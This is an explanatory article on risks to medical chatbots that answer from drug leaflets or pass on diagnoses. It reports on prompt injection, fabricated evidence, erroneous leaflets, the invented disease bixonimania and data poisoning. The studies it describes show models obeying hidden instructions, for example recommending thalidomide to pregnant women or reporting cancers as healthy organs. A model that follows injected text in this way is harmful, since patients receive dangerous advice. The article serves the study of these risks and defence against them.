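# Medical chatbots for diagnosis and medication leaflets: injected text, false information and the evidence needed before clinical use

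## What these chatbots are and how text reaches them

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers questions about health in ordinary language. Recent ones run on a large language model, which is software trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It replies by continuing the text it receives. Some chatbots explain medicines, others record a patient's symptoms before an appointment, and a few are also designed to pass on a diagnosis.

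People already use these chatbots heavily. The Canadian retailer Loblaw launched PC Chat in September 2026 and says the chatbot processed more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI*, a Canadian Press report in Narcity. A survey released by the Canadian Medical Association and cited in the report suggests that about half of Canadians use AI tools to diagnose or treat health problems. Only 27% said they trusted AI to give accurate health information.

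A medical chatbot generates its answer from the text it is given and the patterns it learned in training. That text comes from the developer, the patient, a drug company and sometimes a doctor. Any of them can make a mistake, and an outsider can sometimes insert text of their own.

### Two example systems

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how to protect ten applications of language models, including a booking assistant and a coding tool. Two of the ten are medical, and their simplicity makes them good running examples.

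The medication leaflet chatbot only answers patients' questions about medicines, using the leaflet that comes in each box.

The diagnosis chatbot stands between a patient and a doctor, and the text changes hands several times on the way:

1. The patient describes the symptoms in free text.
2. The model condenses that account into a summary and searches a database with it.
3. If the search finds no suitable answer, the model puts the case to a doctor, who supplies a diagnosis.
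4. The model rewrites the database entry or the doctor's diagnosis in words the patient can follow.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to commercial telemedicine services such as Telmed, where human doctors do the work. In their version, the model summarizes the patient's message at the start and rewrites the diagnosis at the end. If a patient mentions a blood thinner in passing and the summary omits it, the database search runs without it and the doctor may never learn of it. In a carelessly built system, the patient's original message is still in the model's context when it rewrites the diagnosis, so the patient's words can alter what appears under the doctor's name.

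The paper reports no trial of either system, and its judgments of them are arguments about their design. Parts of the diagnosis chatbot exist as prototypes. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* evaluates one that collects a patient's history before the doctor's visit. Physicians drew up checklists from 66 clinical cases, and simulated patients talked to five versions of the chatbot. Physicians then measured how much of each checklist the conversations covered.

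### Context and retrieval

The context is all the text a language model receives when it writes an answer. For the leaflet chatbot, the context contains the developer's standing instructions, some or all of the leaflet, the conversation so far and the patient's latest question. The software joins these end to end and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

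In symbols, let *s* be the developer's instructions, *d* the leaflet text, *q* the patient's question and *a* the answer. The system draws its answer from

P(*a* | *s* + *d* + *q*),

where + means joining the texts into one sequence. Every part of the sequence can shift the probabilities. And if the leaflet's paragraph on kidney disease is missing from *d*, the model has only its training to go on, which may be out of date or may concern a different medicine.

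Retrieval is the step that chooses *d*. A typical system splits its documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and copies the closest passages into the context. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* describes an assistant for infectious disease care in Brazil that works similarly. Its search module finds passages that resemble the query, and the model answers with them in its context.

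Retrieval lets a model with a small context draw on thousands of documents, and developers can replace a document without retraining the model. But retrieval selects passages that resemble the question, so it may miss what the patient most needs to know. For example, a patient who asks whether she can crush a tablet will get the passage on crushing, but may not get the warning that she should not take the medicine at all, because that warning does not mention crushing.

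### Why the model cannot reliably separate orders from information

The formula above does not record who wrote which words. Developers use markers to label the parts, such as the leaflet and the patient's message, and companies train their models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the extra weight is a tendency learned from examples that no rule enforces.

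Prompt injection is text in a model's context that the model treats as an instruction, although it comes from someone with no right to instruct it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data. Engineers prevent SQL injection by fixing the command first and sending the data separately, so the database never reads the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data, and prompt injection exploits this.

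Injected commands are hard to filter out of medication leaflets because leaflets already contain many instructions, such as not to take the medicine in certain conditions, to swallow the tablet whole, or to tell a doctor about other medicines. A chatbot has to pass these on faithfully, so a developer cannot strip every command out of the text. The model has to work out whom each command addresses using only its wording and the surrounding text.

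Training can make a model more resistant to injection, and a separate detector can screen its inputs and outputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree that both help but argue that neither gives a guarantee, because both rely on learned judgement that a determined attacker can probe, and a detector only adds a second model to fool. They note that image recognition researchers have worked on a similar weakness for more than a decade without solving it. They propose leaving the model vulnerable and designing the surrounding software to limit what a successful injection can do.

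Many researchers distinguish direct injection, which arrives in the user's own message, from indirect injection, which arrives in a document or other material that the system reads. The distinction is useful for medical chatbots because different people write the question and the leaflet, and a regulator has approved only the leaflet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop the distinction.

### What a leaflet is

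In the European Union, every medicine pack must contain a leaflet unless the packaging itself carries all the required information. Article 59 of Directive 2001/83/EC sets the leaflet's contents and their order. The leaflet first lists the medicine's name, strength, form and type, then what it treats. It then gives the information patients must know before taking the medicine, starting with contraindications (conditions or other medicines that make it unsafe). The text must agree with the summary of product characteristics, a longer document for health professionals.

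The printed medication leaflet has six numbered sections. In a Spanish leaflet for an epilepsy medicine, published by the national regulator AEMPS, they cover what the medicine is for, what to know before taking it, how to take it, possible side effects, storage, and the contents of the pack.

The company writes the leaflet, and a regulator approves it together with the medicine. The European Medicines Agency assesses medicines sold under a single EU-wide authorisation, and national agencies assess the rest. Approval includes a test on readers. In Austria, 20 people with different levels of education answer questions about sections of the text, and clinical experts assess the results, according to *Package leaflet*, a page from the country's medicines regulator, BASG. The company may not use the leaflet to advertise. The law requires it to list all known side effects with their frequency,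 although BASG acknowledges that the length of the list discourages some people from taking their medicine.

Patients mostly need the leaflet at home, after the doctor or pharmacist has explained everything once. EUPATI's *Package Leaflet (PL)*, a guide for patients, lists the typical questions: whether to take the medicine with food, what side effects to expect, and what to do about a forgotten dose. People would ask a chatbot the same questions. But the leaflet does not settle individual cases. BASG tells readers who find their own illness among the contraindications to consult a doctor.

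EMA (2026) announced the publication of new EU pharmaceutical legislation on 3 December 2026, and it takes effect on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). *EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains that the new acts will replace Directive 2001/83/EC after a transition, which EMA expected to last until 2028 (*Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*). Medicine packs will carry electronic information as well as the paper leaflet, according to the European consumer organisation BEUC (*Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines*).

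The United States has no single counterpart to the European leaflet. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the full label of a prescription drug, which is written for professionals. For some drugs, chiefly those with serious risks that patients need to understand, it also approves a Medication Guide that the pharmacy must give to the patient. A few drugs have other approved patient inserts, and non-prescription medicines carry a standard panel of facts on the pack. With many prescriptions, the patient gets only a pharmacy sheet written by a private publisher and not approved by the FDA. A developer who moves a European leaflet chatbot to the US therefore has to check whether each drug has an approved patient text.

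### Leaflet tools that exist

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite ChatPIL as a real leaflet chatbot. It answers from the package leaflet and can show the passage each answer is based on. The product page, *ChatSmPC & ChatPIL*, describes it as a reading aid for qualified staff, who must check every answer before using it. The vendor does not offer it to patients.

PC Chat is open to the public. Its information on medicines comes from product monographs, the Canadian counterpart of the approved label, and its other answers draw on more than 1,000 Canadian clinical sources. Customers of Loblaw's pharmacies can link their prescription records, which adds more text to the chatbot's context. Loblaw told the Canadian Press that the chatbot defaults to "I don't know" when a question goes beyond its sources. When a reporter typed that she was having chest pains, it ended the conversation and told her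 to call 911 if this might be an emergency.

*Does AI have a place in trustworthy medicines information?* (Michiels, 2025) presents a prototype from Datapharm, a British publisher of medicines information. Michiels argues that the full professional document is too much text to give a model at once. In the prototype, the model queries a database of product information already split into labelled pieces, and the software records its queries. The demonstration used a mock medicine.

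The tool documented in the most detail is MediScan, a mobile application from Austria. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* (Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer a fixed list of questions about each leaflet in advance. For narrow questions, such as what to do about a missed dose, the software sent the model the whole leaflet. For broad chapters, it first had the model extract the chapter and then asked follow-up questions about the extract, which in one example cut the amount of text processed by 65%. Each leaflet took 42 calls to the model.

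The answers fill 36 fixed fields. Software then maps the fields to FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. A server checks that each record has the right structure, and the application displays the result. Patients never question the model directly, so MediScan is more like a searchable leaflet than a chatbot.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues compared the fields with the original text of ten leaflets for medicines taken by mouth, marking each field right or wrong. Twenty of the 36 fields, including contraindications, were right every time. Precautions were right in only 20% of leaflets, interactions with other medicines in 30% and side effects in 40%. The marking was strict, since one missing item made a whole list wrong, and no pharmacist checked it. Ten leaflets and an older model are also weak evidence of how a new system would do. All ten sets of records passed the server's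 check, but that check covers only form, so a record can pass even if it leaves out an interaction that matters to the patient.

### An instruction, a falsehood or a gap

Three different faults can spoil an answer from a leaflet.

A chatbot can follow instructions hidden in text that a patient pastes into the chat. For example, a patient might copy a paragraph about her medicine from a website without knowing that it contains hidden text telling the model to leave out the contraindications. If the chatbot follows that instruction, its reply will omit them, even though nobody has changed the leaflet itself.

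Text can also contain false information without containing any instructions. For example, a patient might misread his leaflet and tell the chatbot that it allows eight tablets a day when the limit is four, and the model might then plan his doses around the wrong number. Such an error does the same damage whether someone plants it on purpose or it comes from an honest mistake or an outdated copy of the leaflet. The model can also produce false information itself. In early tests of MediScan, it gave doses for age groups that the leaflet never mentioned. Kirchsteiger and colleagues largely fixed this by telling the model to answer "None" when the leaflet didn't contain the information.

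The text that reaches a chatbot can also leave out information it needs. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a pharmacy assistant that compares a customer's conditions with the contraindications of emergency contraceptive pills, and notes that a customer with asthma is unlikely to describe it as "Asthma, for which I take medication containing glucocorticoids". If she says only "asthma", or does not mention it, the assistant lacks the detail about her medication. Unless it asks a further question, she may never receive the warning, even if everything it tells her is true.

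A test that checks only whether answers are correct can easily miss gaps of this kind. In *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about 50 widely used medicines and scored its answers separately for accuracy, which averaged 88.7%, and completeness, which averaged 76.7%. They tested a version from 2024 or earlier, and the gap between the two scores may well have narrowed since.

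The faults overlap. The hidden text that suppresses a contraindication, for example, is an injection that leaves a gap in the information the patient receives. It is still important to identify where a fault entered, because a remedy for one may not fix the others. A detector that looks for hidden instructions won't catch a wrong dose stated plainly, and removing every untrusted word from the context won't help the customer who never mentioned her asthma.

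## Which text can be trusted

A developer can trust a text in the chatbot's context if its author is reliable and nobody could have changed it on the way to the model. A leaflet has a reliable source, because a drug company writes it and a regulator approves it. But if the developer copies it from a website that republishes medicine information, the website's owner or anyone who breaks into the site can change the wording, and the copy will still carry the drug company's name.

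How far a chatbot should trust a source also depends on the subject. A patient is the best source on her own symptoms but a poor one on the maximum dose of her medicine. A leaflet is a good source on the medicine, but nothing in it should change how the chatbot behaves.

### Who the designers expect to attack

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that leaflets contain no injected text, because the pharmaceutical industry is heavily regulated. For the diagnosis chatbot, they assume that the database and the doctor are trustworthy. These assumptions leave the user as the possible attacker in both systems.

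A hostile user of the leaflet chatbot would try to get an illegal answer out of it. The law varies by country, but the examples given are remarks about a competitor's product, medical advice that isn't in the leaflet, and a false statement about a side effect. A hostile user of the diagnosis chatbot would try to change what the model writes on behalf of the doctor or the database, so that the system appears to give false information or treat a patient badly. The harm described is mostly to the company, which could lose its reputation or face legal action.

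Patients have more reason to worry that somebody else's text will corrupt the answers they receive. An honest user may paste in text that contains hidden instructions, or software between the patient and the model can alter a message. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated the second attack. A developer therefore has reason to distrust the user's message even when the user is honest.

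Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more suspicious of documents that strangers write. In their examples, a job applicant can hide instructions to a screening system in tiny or white text in a résumé, and an attacker can plant instructions in a product review. They exempt leaflets because of who writes and approves them. A drug company is unlikely to plant an attack in its own leaflet, but companies make mistakes, and regulators do not check every copy that ends up on the internet.

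### Official leaflets with mistakes in them

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) publishes notices about defects in medicines already on sale, and several from 2025 and 2026 concern leaflets.

In one case, the approved text was wrong. Community Pharmacy England's *MHRA Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* (2026) reproduces a notice of 11 May about loperamide tablets, a treatment for diarrhoea. These tablets dissolve on the tongue without water, but the instructions in the leaflet were to swallow them whole with a drink. The leaflet also left out a side effect, a burning or prickling sensation of the tongue, which may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people. The company, Milpharm, had first distributed the two affected batches on 17 December 2025, almost five months before the notice. The rest of the leaflet was correct, and Milpharm had no reports of related harm.

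A leaflet chatbot would have repeated both mistakes. If it showed the passage behind each answer, the patient would have seen an official source for the wrong instruction. The carton had the right instruction, and the notice advised patients to follow it, but a chatbot restricted to the leaflet would not have had the carton or the notice in its context.

More often, the company packed the wrong leaflet or an outdated one. MHRA (2026) announced a recall of flucloxacillin capsules on 30 June because some packs contained the leaflet for amoxicillin, a different antibiotic. MHRA's *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* for benzylpenicillin benzathine covers batches of this injectable penicillin that went out with an outdated leaflet. In March, MHRA (2026) reported that the leaflet in some batches of the injection Onkotrone had out-of-date information on how long women need contraception after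 stopping treatment. MHRA's 2025 *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* for moclobemide concerned leaflets that lacked important updated safety information.

A chatbot could do better than the printed leaflet in some of these cases. If it fetches the current approved text for the right medicine, it will give the correct contraception advice while the leaflet in the box gives the old advice. But a patient who compares the two will see only that they disagree, and she may well believe the leaflet. The chatbot would need to show the date of its text and suggest that she ask a pharmacist.

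Comparing documents also fails to reveal a mistake they share. MHRA's *Class 3 Medicines Recall* for the painkiller Napralief, first published in April 2026, describes text missing from both the carton and the leaflet. The leaflet's gaps were in section 2, on what to know before taking the medicine, and section 3, on how to take it. The Pharmacist's *Four batches of Levetiracetam ‘missing safety information’* reported that, for four batches of the epilepsy medicine, both the leaflet and the longer document for professionals lacked required safety information, so a developer who compared the two could have missed the gap.

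These notices cover only defects that somebody found and reported, so they do not show how common leaflet mistakes are. None of them reports a leaflet with injected instructions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give no example of one. Their assumption is therefore reasonable with regard to deliberate attacks on the official text, but it does not guarantee that the text is correct, complete or current.

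### Copies of the leaflet

The regulator approves one particular text. A chatbot may receive a copy that differs from it, and each way of making a copy brings its own errors:

- **Scanned copies.** Software that turns an image into text can lose a decimal point, which would change 2.5 mg into 25 mg. It can also mix up the columns of a dosing table.
- **Translated copies.** A translation can drop a "not" or confuse "once" with "one". Regulators approve some translations, but they do not check one that a developer makes with a language model.
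- **Scraped copies.** A program that collects text from websites depends on whoever runs each site. It may also pick up text that is in the page's code but that a visitor never sees.
- **Superseded copies.** The text was correct when the regulator approved it, but a newer version has replaced it. If the developer downloaded the leaflet once and never checked again, patients will keep getting the old advice.

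A mistake in the chatbot's copy of a leaflet can affect everyone who asks about that medicine, whereas a printing mistake affects only the patients who receive the faulty batch. However, the developer can correct the chatbot's copy for everyone at once.

Developers can avoid many of these errors by taking the text directly from the regulator or the company and recording its version. They can also compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum proves only that the copy is identical to the original, so the loperamide leaflet would have passed this check.

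### An invented eye disease

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the diagnosis chatbot's database is trustworthy, but do not specify what it contains. If it contains research papers, or if the chatbot can search the web, its answers depend on what people can publish. An experiment in Sweden showed that a made-up disease can get into chatbots' answers with little effort.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly came from using screens and caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two papers about it in early 2024. The papers appeared on a preprint server, a website that hosts studies before other scientists have reviewed them.

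The team made sure anyone who read the papers would realise they were fake. The later paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Its acknowledgements include thanks to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" for funding and "its work in advanced trickery". Some participants have skin types Q and Z, although the scale dermatologists use runs from I to VI. The "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green to red. The authors are fictitious, and the first author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". At least one of the papers stated outright that it was made up.

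In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot still described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Futurism reports that the search engine Perplexity also presented the disease as real. Some of these answers came after a user asked about bixonimania by name, which prompts a model to describe it. Others came after questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and these are more worrying for a diagnosis chatbot because a patient could receive the false diagnosis without having heard of the disease.

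It is unclear how the fabricated disease reached each chatbot, but web search is a more likely source than training data for at least some of the April answers. The team only began posting in early 2024, and companies usually collect training data months before they release a model. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an incident entry labelled as AI-generated, points to training data instead. The later paper cannot have been the source of any April answer, since the server posted it on 6 May.

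The published reports quote individual answers, so they do not show how often chatbots made the mistake. Most of the quoted answers come from old models, but the mistake still occurred in March 2026. *Nature* first received an answer from ChatGPT that the condition was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but when it asked again a few days later, the answer treated the condition as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

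Some doctors also missed the clues. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), who work in a hospital dermatology department, cited one of the fake preprints in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. The journal *Cureus* published their study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes in November 2024 and later retracted it. Futurism reports that the retraction notice mentions three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease.

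This casts doubt on the assumption that the database and the doctor are trustworthy. Even a database restricted to peer-reviewed journals could contain false information, since one such journal carried a citation to bixonimania for more than a year. If the chatbot refers a case to a doctor, the doctor may have read the same literature. Examining the patient would give the doctor evidence that doesn't depend on the literature, but with the diagnosis chatbot the doctor works from the model's summary.

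The server withdrew the preprint *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April 2026, after 23 months online, because of "fabricated and non-authentic content". Withdrawal stops new readers from mistaking it for research, but it does not remove the text from existing copies or from models already trained on it.

### False text in the training data

A model's training also affects its answers, especially when the context does not contain the information needed to answer. The training data includes large amounts of text from the open web, and neither the patient nor the chatbot's developer can usually inspect it.

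Data poisoning is an attack that adds false text to a model's training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much false text it would take to do damage. They used an OpenAI model to write false medical articles and mixed them into The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used to train language models. They trained some models on the poisoned data and others on the clean data, and reviewers read hundreds of passages generated by both groups of models.

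In one test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The false text came to 2,000 articles and cost US$5 to generate, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

An attacker without access to the company that trains a model could still get false text into the training data through a website that the company copies. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the lead researcher works, explains that false articles could sit in a page's invisible code until a program collects them. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts the parts of The Pile, a training dataset, by how easily an outsider could add false text. It classes general web pages, discussion forums and video subtitles as vulnerable,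 and PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, as stable. Names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in the dataset, so there may be few correct articles to counter a false one about a medicine.

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard medical tests. Most of these tests ask a model to choose from fixed answers to exam questions, or to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". The questions range over all of medicine, whereas the false articles concerned a few chosen topics, so a model can give dangerous advice about one vaccine and lose hardly any marks. The human reviewers found the difference because they asked the models to write freely about the poisoned topics, a method that works only if the tester already knows which topics to check.

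Alber and colleagues also tested a defence. Another model extracts each medical claim from an answer, and software looks for it in a knowledge graph, a database of known relations such as which medicine treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. The study also gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught, *R*, with the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, *P*:

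F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *R* = 0.919 and F1 = 0.857, *P* is about 0.80, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The graph also has to be correct and up to date, since it cannot be used to confirm a claim about a new medicine until someone adds the relevant facts.

It is hard to know how well these results apply to current chatbots. NYU Langone's summary names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets, but the supplement describes models the team trained itself, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are very small by today's standards. They completed short fragments of text and lacked the extra training that teaches a commercial chatbot to answer carefully.

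Larger models may not be much safer from poisoned training data. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise every model, and larger models or datasets did not require more. If that holds more widely, risk should be measured by the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the data. But the result may not apply to false medical claims, because the experiment used a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. Most training text never mentions the trigger, whereas a false claim about a common medicine is contradicted by many true ones.

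For a chatbot that retrieves documents, instructions injected into those documents are probably a more urgent problem than poisoned training data. An attacker who changes a web page can affect the next answer that draws on it, whereas poisoned data has no effect until a company collects it and trains a new model, and even then the effect is uncertain. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also concludes that injected instructions are often the more pressing risk, and it recommends checking where each retrieved document came from.

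### Who can change each text

The table covers the text that can reach the two example systems, along with the linked health records that some chatbots use. It includes honest mistakes as well as attacks.

| Text | Who can alter it | Could the patient notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The developer's staff, or an intruder in its systems | No, because patients do not normally see them |
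| Approved leaflet, direct from the regulator or company | The company and the regulator | Sometimes, if the carton or a pharmacist contradicts it |
| Paper leaflet that the patient copies or photographs | The company, by packing the wrong or an outdated version | Yes if it names another medicine; rarely if it is outdated |
| Scanned, translated or scraped leaflet | Whoever makes the copy or runs the website | Only by comparing it with a correct leaflet |
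| Patient's own message | The patient, the author of any text she pastes in, and software that handles the message | She can check her own words, but may miss hidden text or later changes |
| Linked health records | Doctors, pharmacists and record-keeping staff, who may enter a false statement by mistake | Sometimes, if she can read the record and knows her history |
| Research papers and web pages | Almost anyone who can publish online | Only if the chatbot links to the source and she reads it critically |
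| Diagnosis database | Its editors and the authors of the material they include | Rarely |
| Model's summary of the symptoms | The model, and anyone whose text influences it | Only if the chatbot shows it to her before the search |
| Doctor's diagnosis | The doctor, and the model that rewrites it | Only if she can also see the doctor's own words |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the model's developer collects | No |

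## Instructions hidden in the text

A hidden instruction can reach a medical chatbot through the patient's message, a photograph or a document the software retrieves. Researchers measure how often models follow such instructions by planting them and counting the unsafe answers. The share of attempts that produce an unsafe answer, called the attack success rate, depends as much on the attack and the definition of "unsafe" as on the model.

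### Instructions in the patient's message

In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, a simulated patient talked to a model in one of 12 scenarios. Each conversation had six turns: the complaint, a clinical assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety and the follow-up advice. At the third turn, the researchers' software added a hidden instruction to the patient's request. The researchers then checked whether the main recommendation was unsafe or contraindicated, and whether the bad advice remained two turns later.

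The researchers tested three small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All three are general-purpose models, although the abstract refers to "commercial medical" models. Each model went through every scenario three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations, or 94.4%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice every time, and Claude gave it in 30 of 36. In the controls, the models gave unsafe advice only four times, so the injection caused nearly all of the failures.

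The safety question at the fifth turn, which a careful patient might ask, often failed to help. The unsafe recommendation was still present at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). This happened in 14 of 36 conversations with Claude, compared with 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 31 for Gemini. In the opioid scenarios, however, 10 of the 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate advice by the last turn, compared with 18 of the 36 attacked conversations, so the injection explains only part of that result.

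The scenarios differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Five promote red ginseng, a herbal remedy, to patients with conditions such as diabetes or cancer. Four promote oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a cough, a headache or toothache. One recommends the opioid meperidine with a type of antidepressant, a combination that can be fatal. The last two recommend thalidomide or methotrexate, which can both cause severe birth defects, to pregnant women. All 45 ginseng attacks worked, but so did 57 of the other 63 (90%), so the ginseng scenarios do not explain the high overall rate.

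The 108 conversations repeat 12 scenarios, so they are less informative than 108 different cases would be. A model that follows an injected instruction once will probably do so again when the researchers rerun the conversation.

### Tailored advice and fabricated evidence

Lee and colleagues used two kinds of injection. In one, used in seven scenarios, the hidden instruction drew on the patient's details to make the harmful recommendation look like ordinary medical reasoning. They suggest this works best for products with some legitimate use or weak supporting evidence, such as ginseng and opioids, because the model has no clear rule against recommending them.

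In the five most dangerous scenarios, the injected text included fabricated evidence: a fake meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier trials) or a fake guideline extract, attributed to a reputable source. A model that cannot look up the source can judge the evidence only by its wording, and it is easy to imitate the wording of a medical abstract.

The published counts imply that tailored advice succeeded in 60 of 63 conversations and fabricated evidence in 42 of 45. These similar rates do not show that the strategies are equally effective, because each scenario used only one of them. The researchers also did not test the fabricated evidence without an instruction, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from each.

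The paper also appears to swap two of its harm levels. Each scenario has nine attacked conversations (three runs on each of three models). The paper lists four high-harm scenarios and five extremely high-harm scenarios, so there should be 36 and 45 conversations respectively, but the results show 45 and 36.

| Harm level | Scenarios | Published result | Result with the labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
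| Moderate | 3 | 27 of 27 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| High | 4 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |
| Extremely high | 5 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The abstract's figure of 91.7% for successful attacks in the most harmful scenarios should be 93.3%. Six attacks failed, all against Claude. Three were attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, which is in the extremely high harm group, and three were attempts to make it recommend oxycodone for coughs, which is in the high harm group. Three failures out of 45 attacks in the extremely high group give a success rate of 93.3%, and three out of 36 in the high group give 91.7%. The correction does not affect the conclusion.

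*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects in earlier tests that gave models real patient notes with either a normal or a malicious prompt. With the malicious prompt, GPT-4o's rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%, and its rate of recommending vaccines fell from 88% to 6%. The attacker in these tests wrote the prompt for the whole task, which gives more control than slipping an instruction into a patient's message.

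One older medical model, PMC-LLaMA 13B, was less affected, with dangerous combinations rising only from 2.5% to 11.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its poor ability to follow any instructions. Developers cannot use this weakness as a defence, because a chatbot has to follow their instructions too.

### Five runs of the thalidomide attack

Lee and colleagues next tested whether larger models were safer. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet a scenario in which a pregnant woman had nausea. They used a refined attack and added the hidden instruction to her first message instead of her third. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude did so in four of five. Without the injection, none of the models recommended it in five runs.

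GPT-5 and Gemini referred to the injected content from their first reply onwards. In the runs where the attack worked, Claude first referred to it in the second or third turn. In the run where the attack failed, Claude referred to it and then corrected itself.

Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others. The probability of five successes in a row is then

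*p*⁵.

If the true rate were 48%, the chance of getting five out of five would be about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Five out of five is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 48% to 100%, and four out of five with any from about 28% to 99%. These ranges overlap too much for the test to show whether Claude was more resistant than the others.

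The test is stronger evidence that the injection had some effect. GPT-5 gave five unsafe answers in ten runs, all in the attacked runs. If the injection had made no difference, the chance of that split would be 1 in 252. For Claude's four unsafe answers, the equivalent chance is 1 in 42. So the attack could make large commercial models recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman, but the test doesn't show how often it would work or whether it would work with other drugs.

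The results also cannot show whether larger models are safer or less safe, because the researchers changed the attack between tests. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three of its attacked runs, whereas the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which faced the later attack, usually recommended it.

### What an attacker in the browser gains

In the thalidomide test, code in the patient's browser changed her message before it reached the model. Lee and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension or plug-in could do this to a real patient.

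But an attacker who can change what the browser sends can usually also change what it displays. He could let the model answer correctly, then replace its answer on the screen with his own. This would work against every model, however well trained, whereas an injection sometimes fails.

Injection saves such an attacker work, because the model writes the false advice, fits it to the patient and supports it in answers to her follow-up questions. He could get the same result by connecting the patient to his own model, but that takes more effort. For the diagnosis chatbot, the more important advantage is that a changed message also reaches the model's summary, the database search and the doctor, whereas a false answer on the screen misleads only the patient.

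Injection also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the injected text passes through the developer's servers, where staff or a detector may find it. A change made only on the patient's screen leaves no trace on those servers.

Only the patient reads the leaflet chatbot's output, so injecting text through her browser adds little to the danger of the browser already being compromised. The remedy is to remove the malicious extension, since a model more resistant to injected text would not protect her.

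Injection is much more useful to someone who can supply text to the chatbot but cannot change its answers, such as the owner of a website that the chatbot searches. Lee and colleagues mention this route and write that prompt injections "require no privileged access", which is true of a web page with hidden instructions but not of the browser attack they simulated. Their results are closer to the case of a patient who pastes in text from elsewhere, because in both cases the instruction is in the patient's own message.

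### Instructions in medical images

Patients also send photographs, of a leaflet or a mole for example, and a model that reads images can read text in them that a person overlooks. Before the studies of patient conversations appeared, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They used 18 images, each from a different patient with a confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. The hidden instruction was to report that the organ looked healthy.

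The researchers made 594 attacks on four models, placing a hidden instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. The hidden instructions raised the share of cancers missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions in the preceding image did less damage overall.

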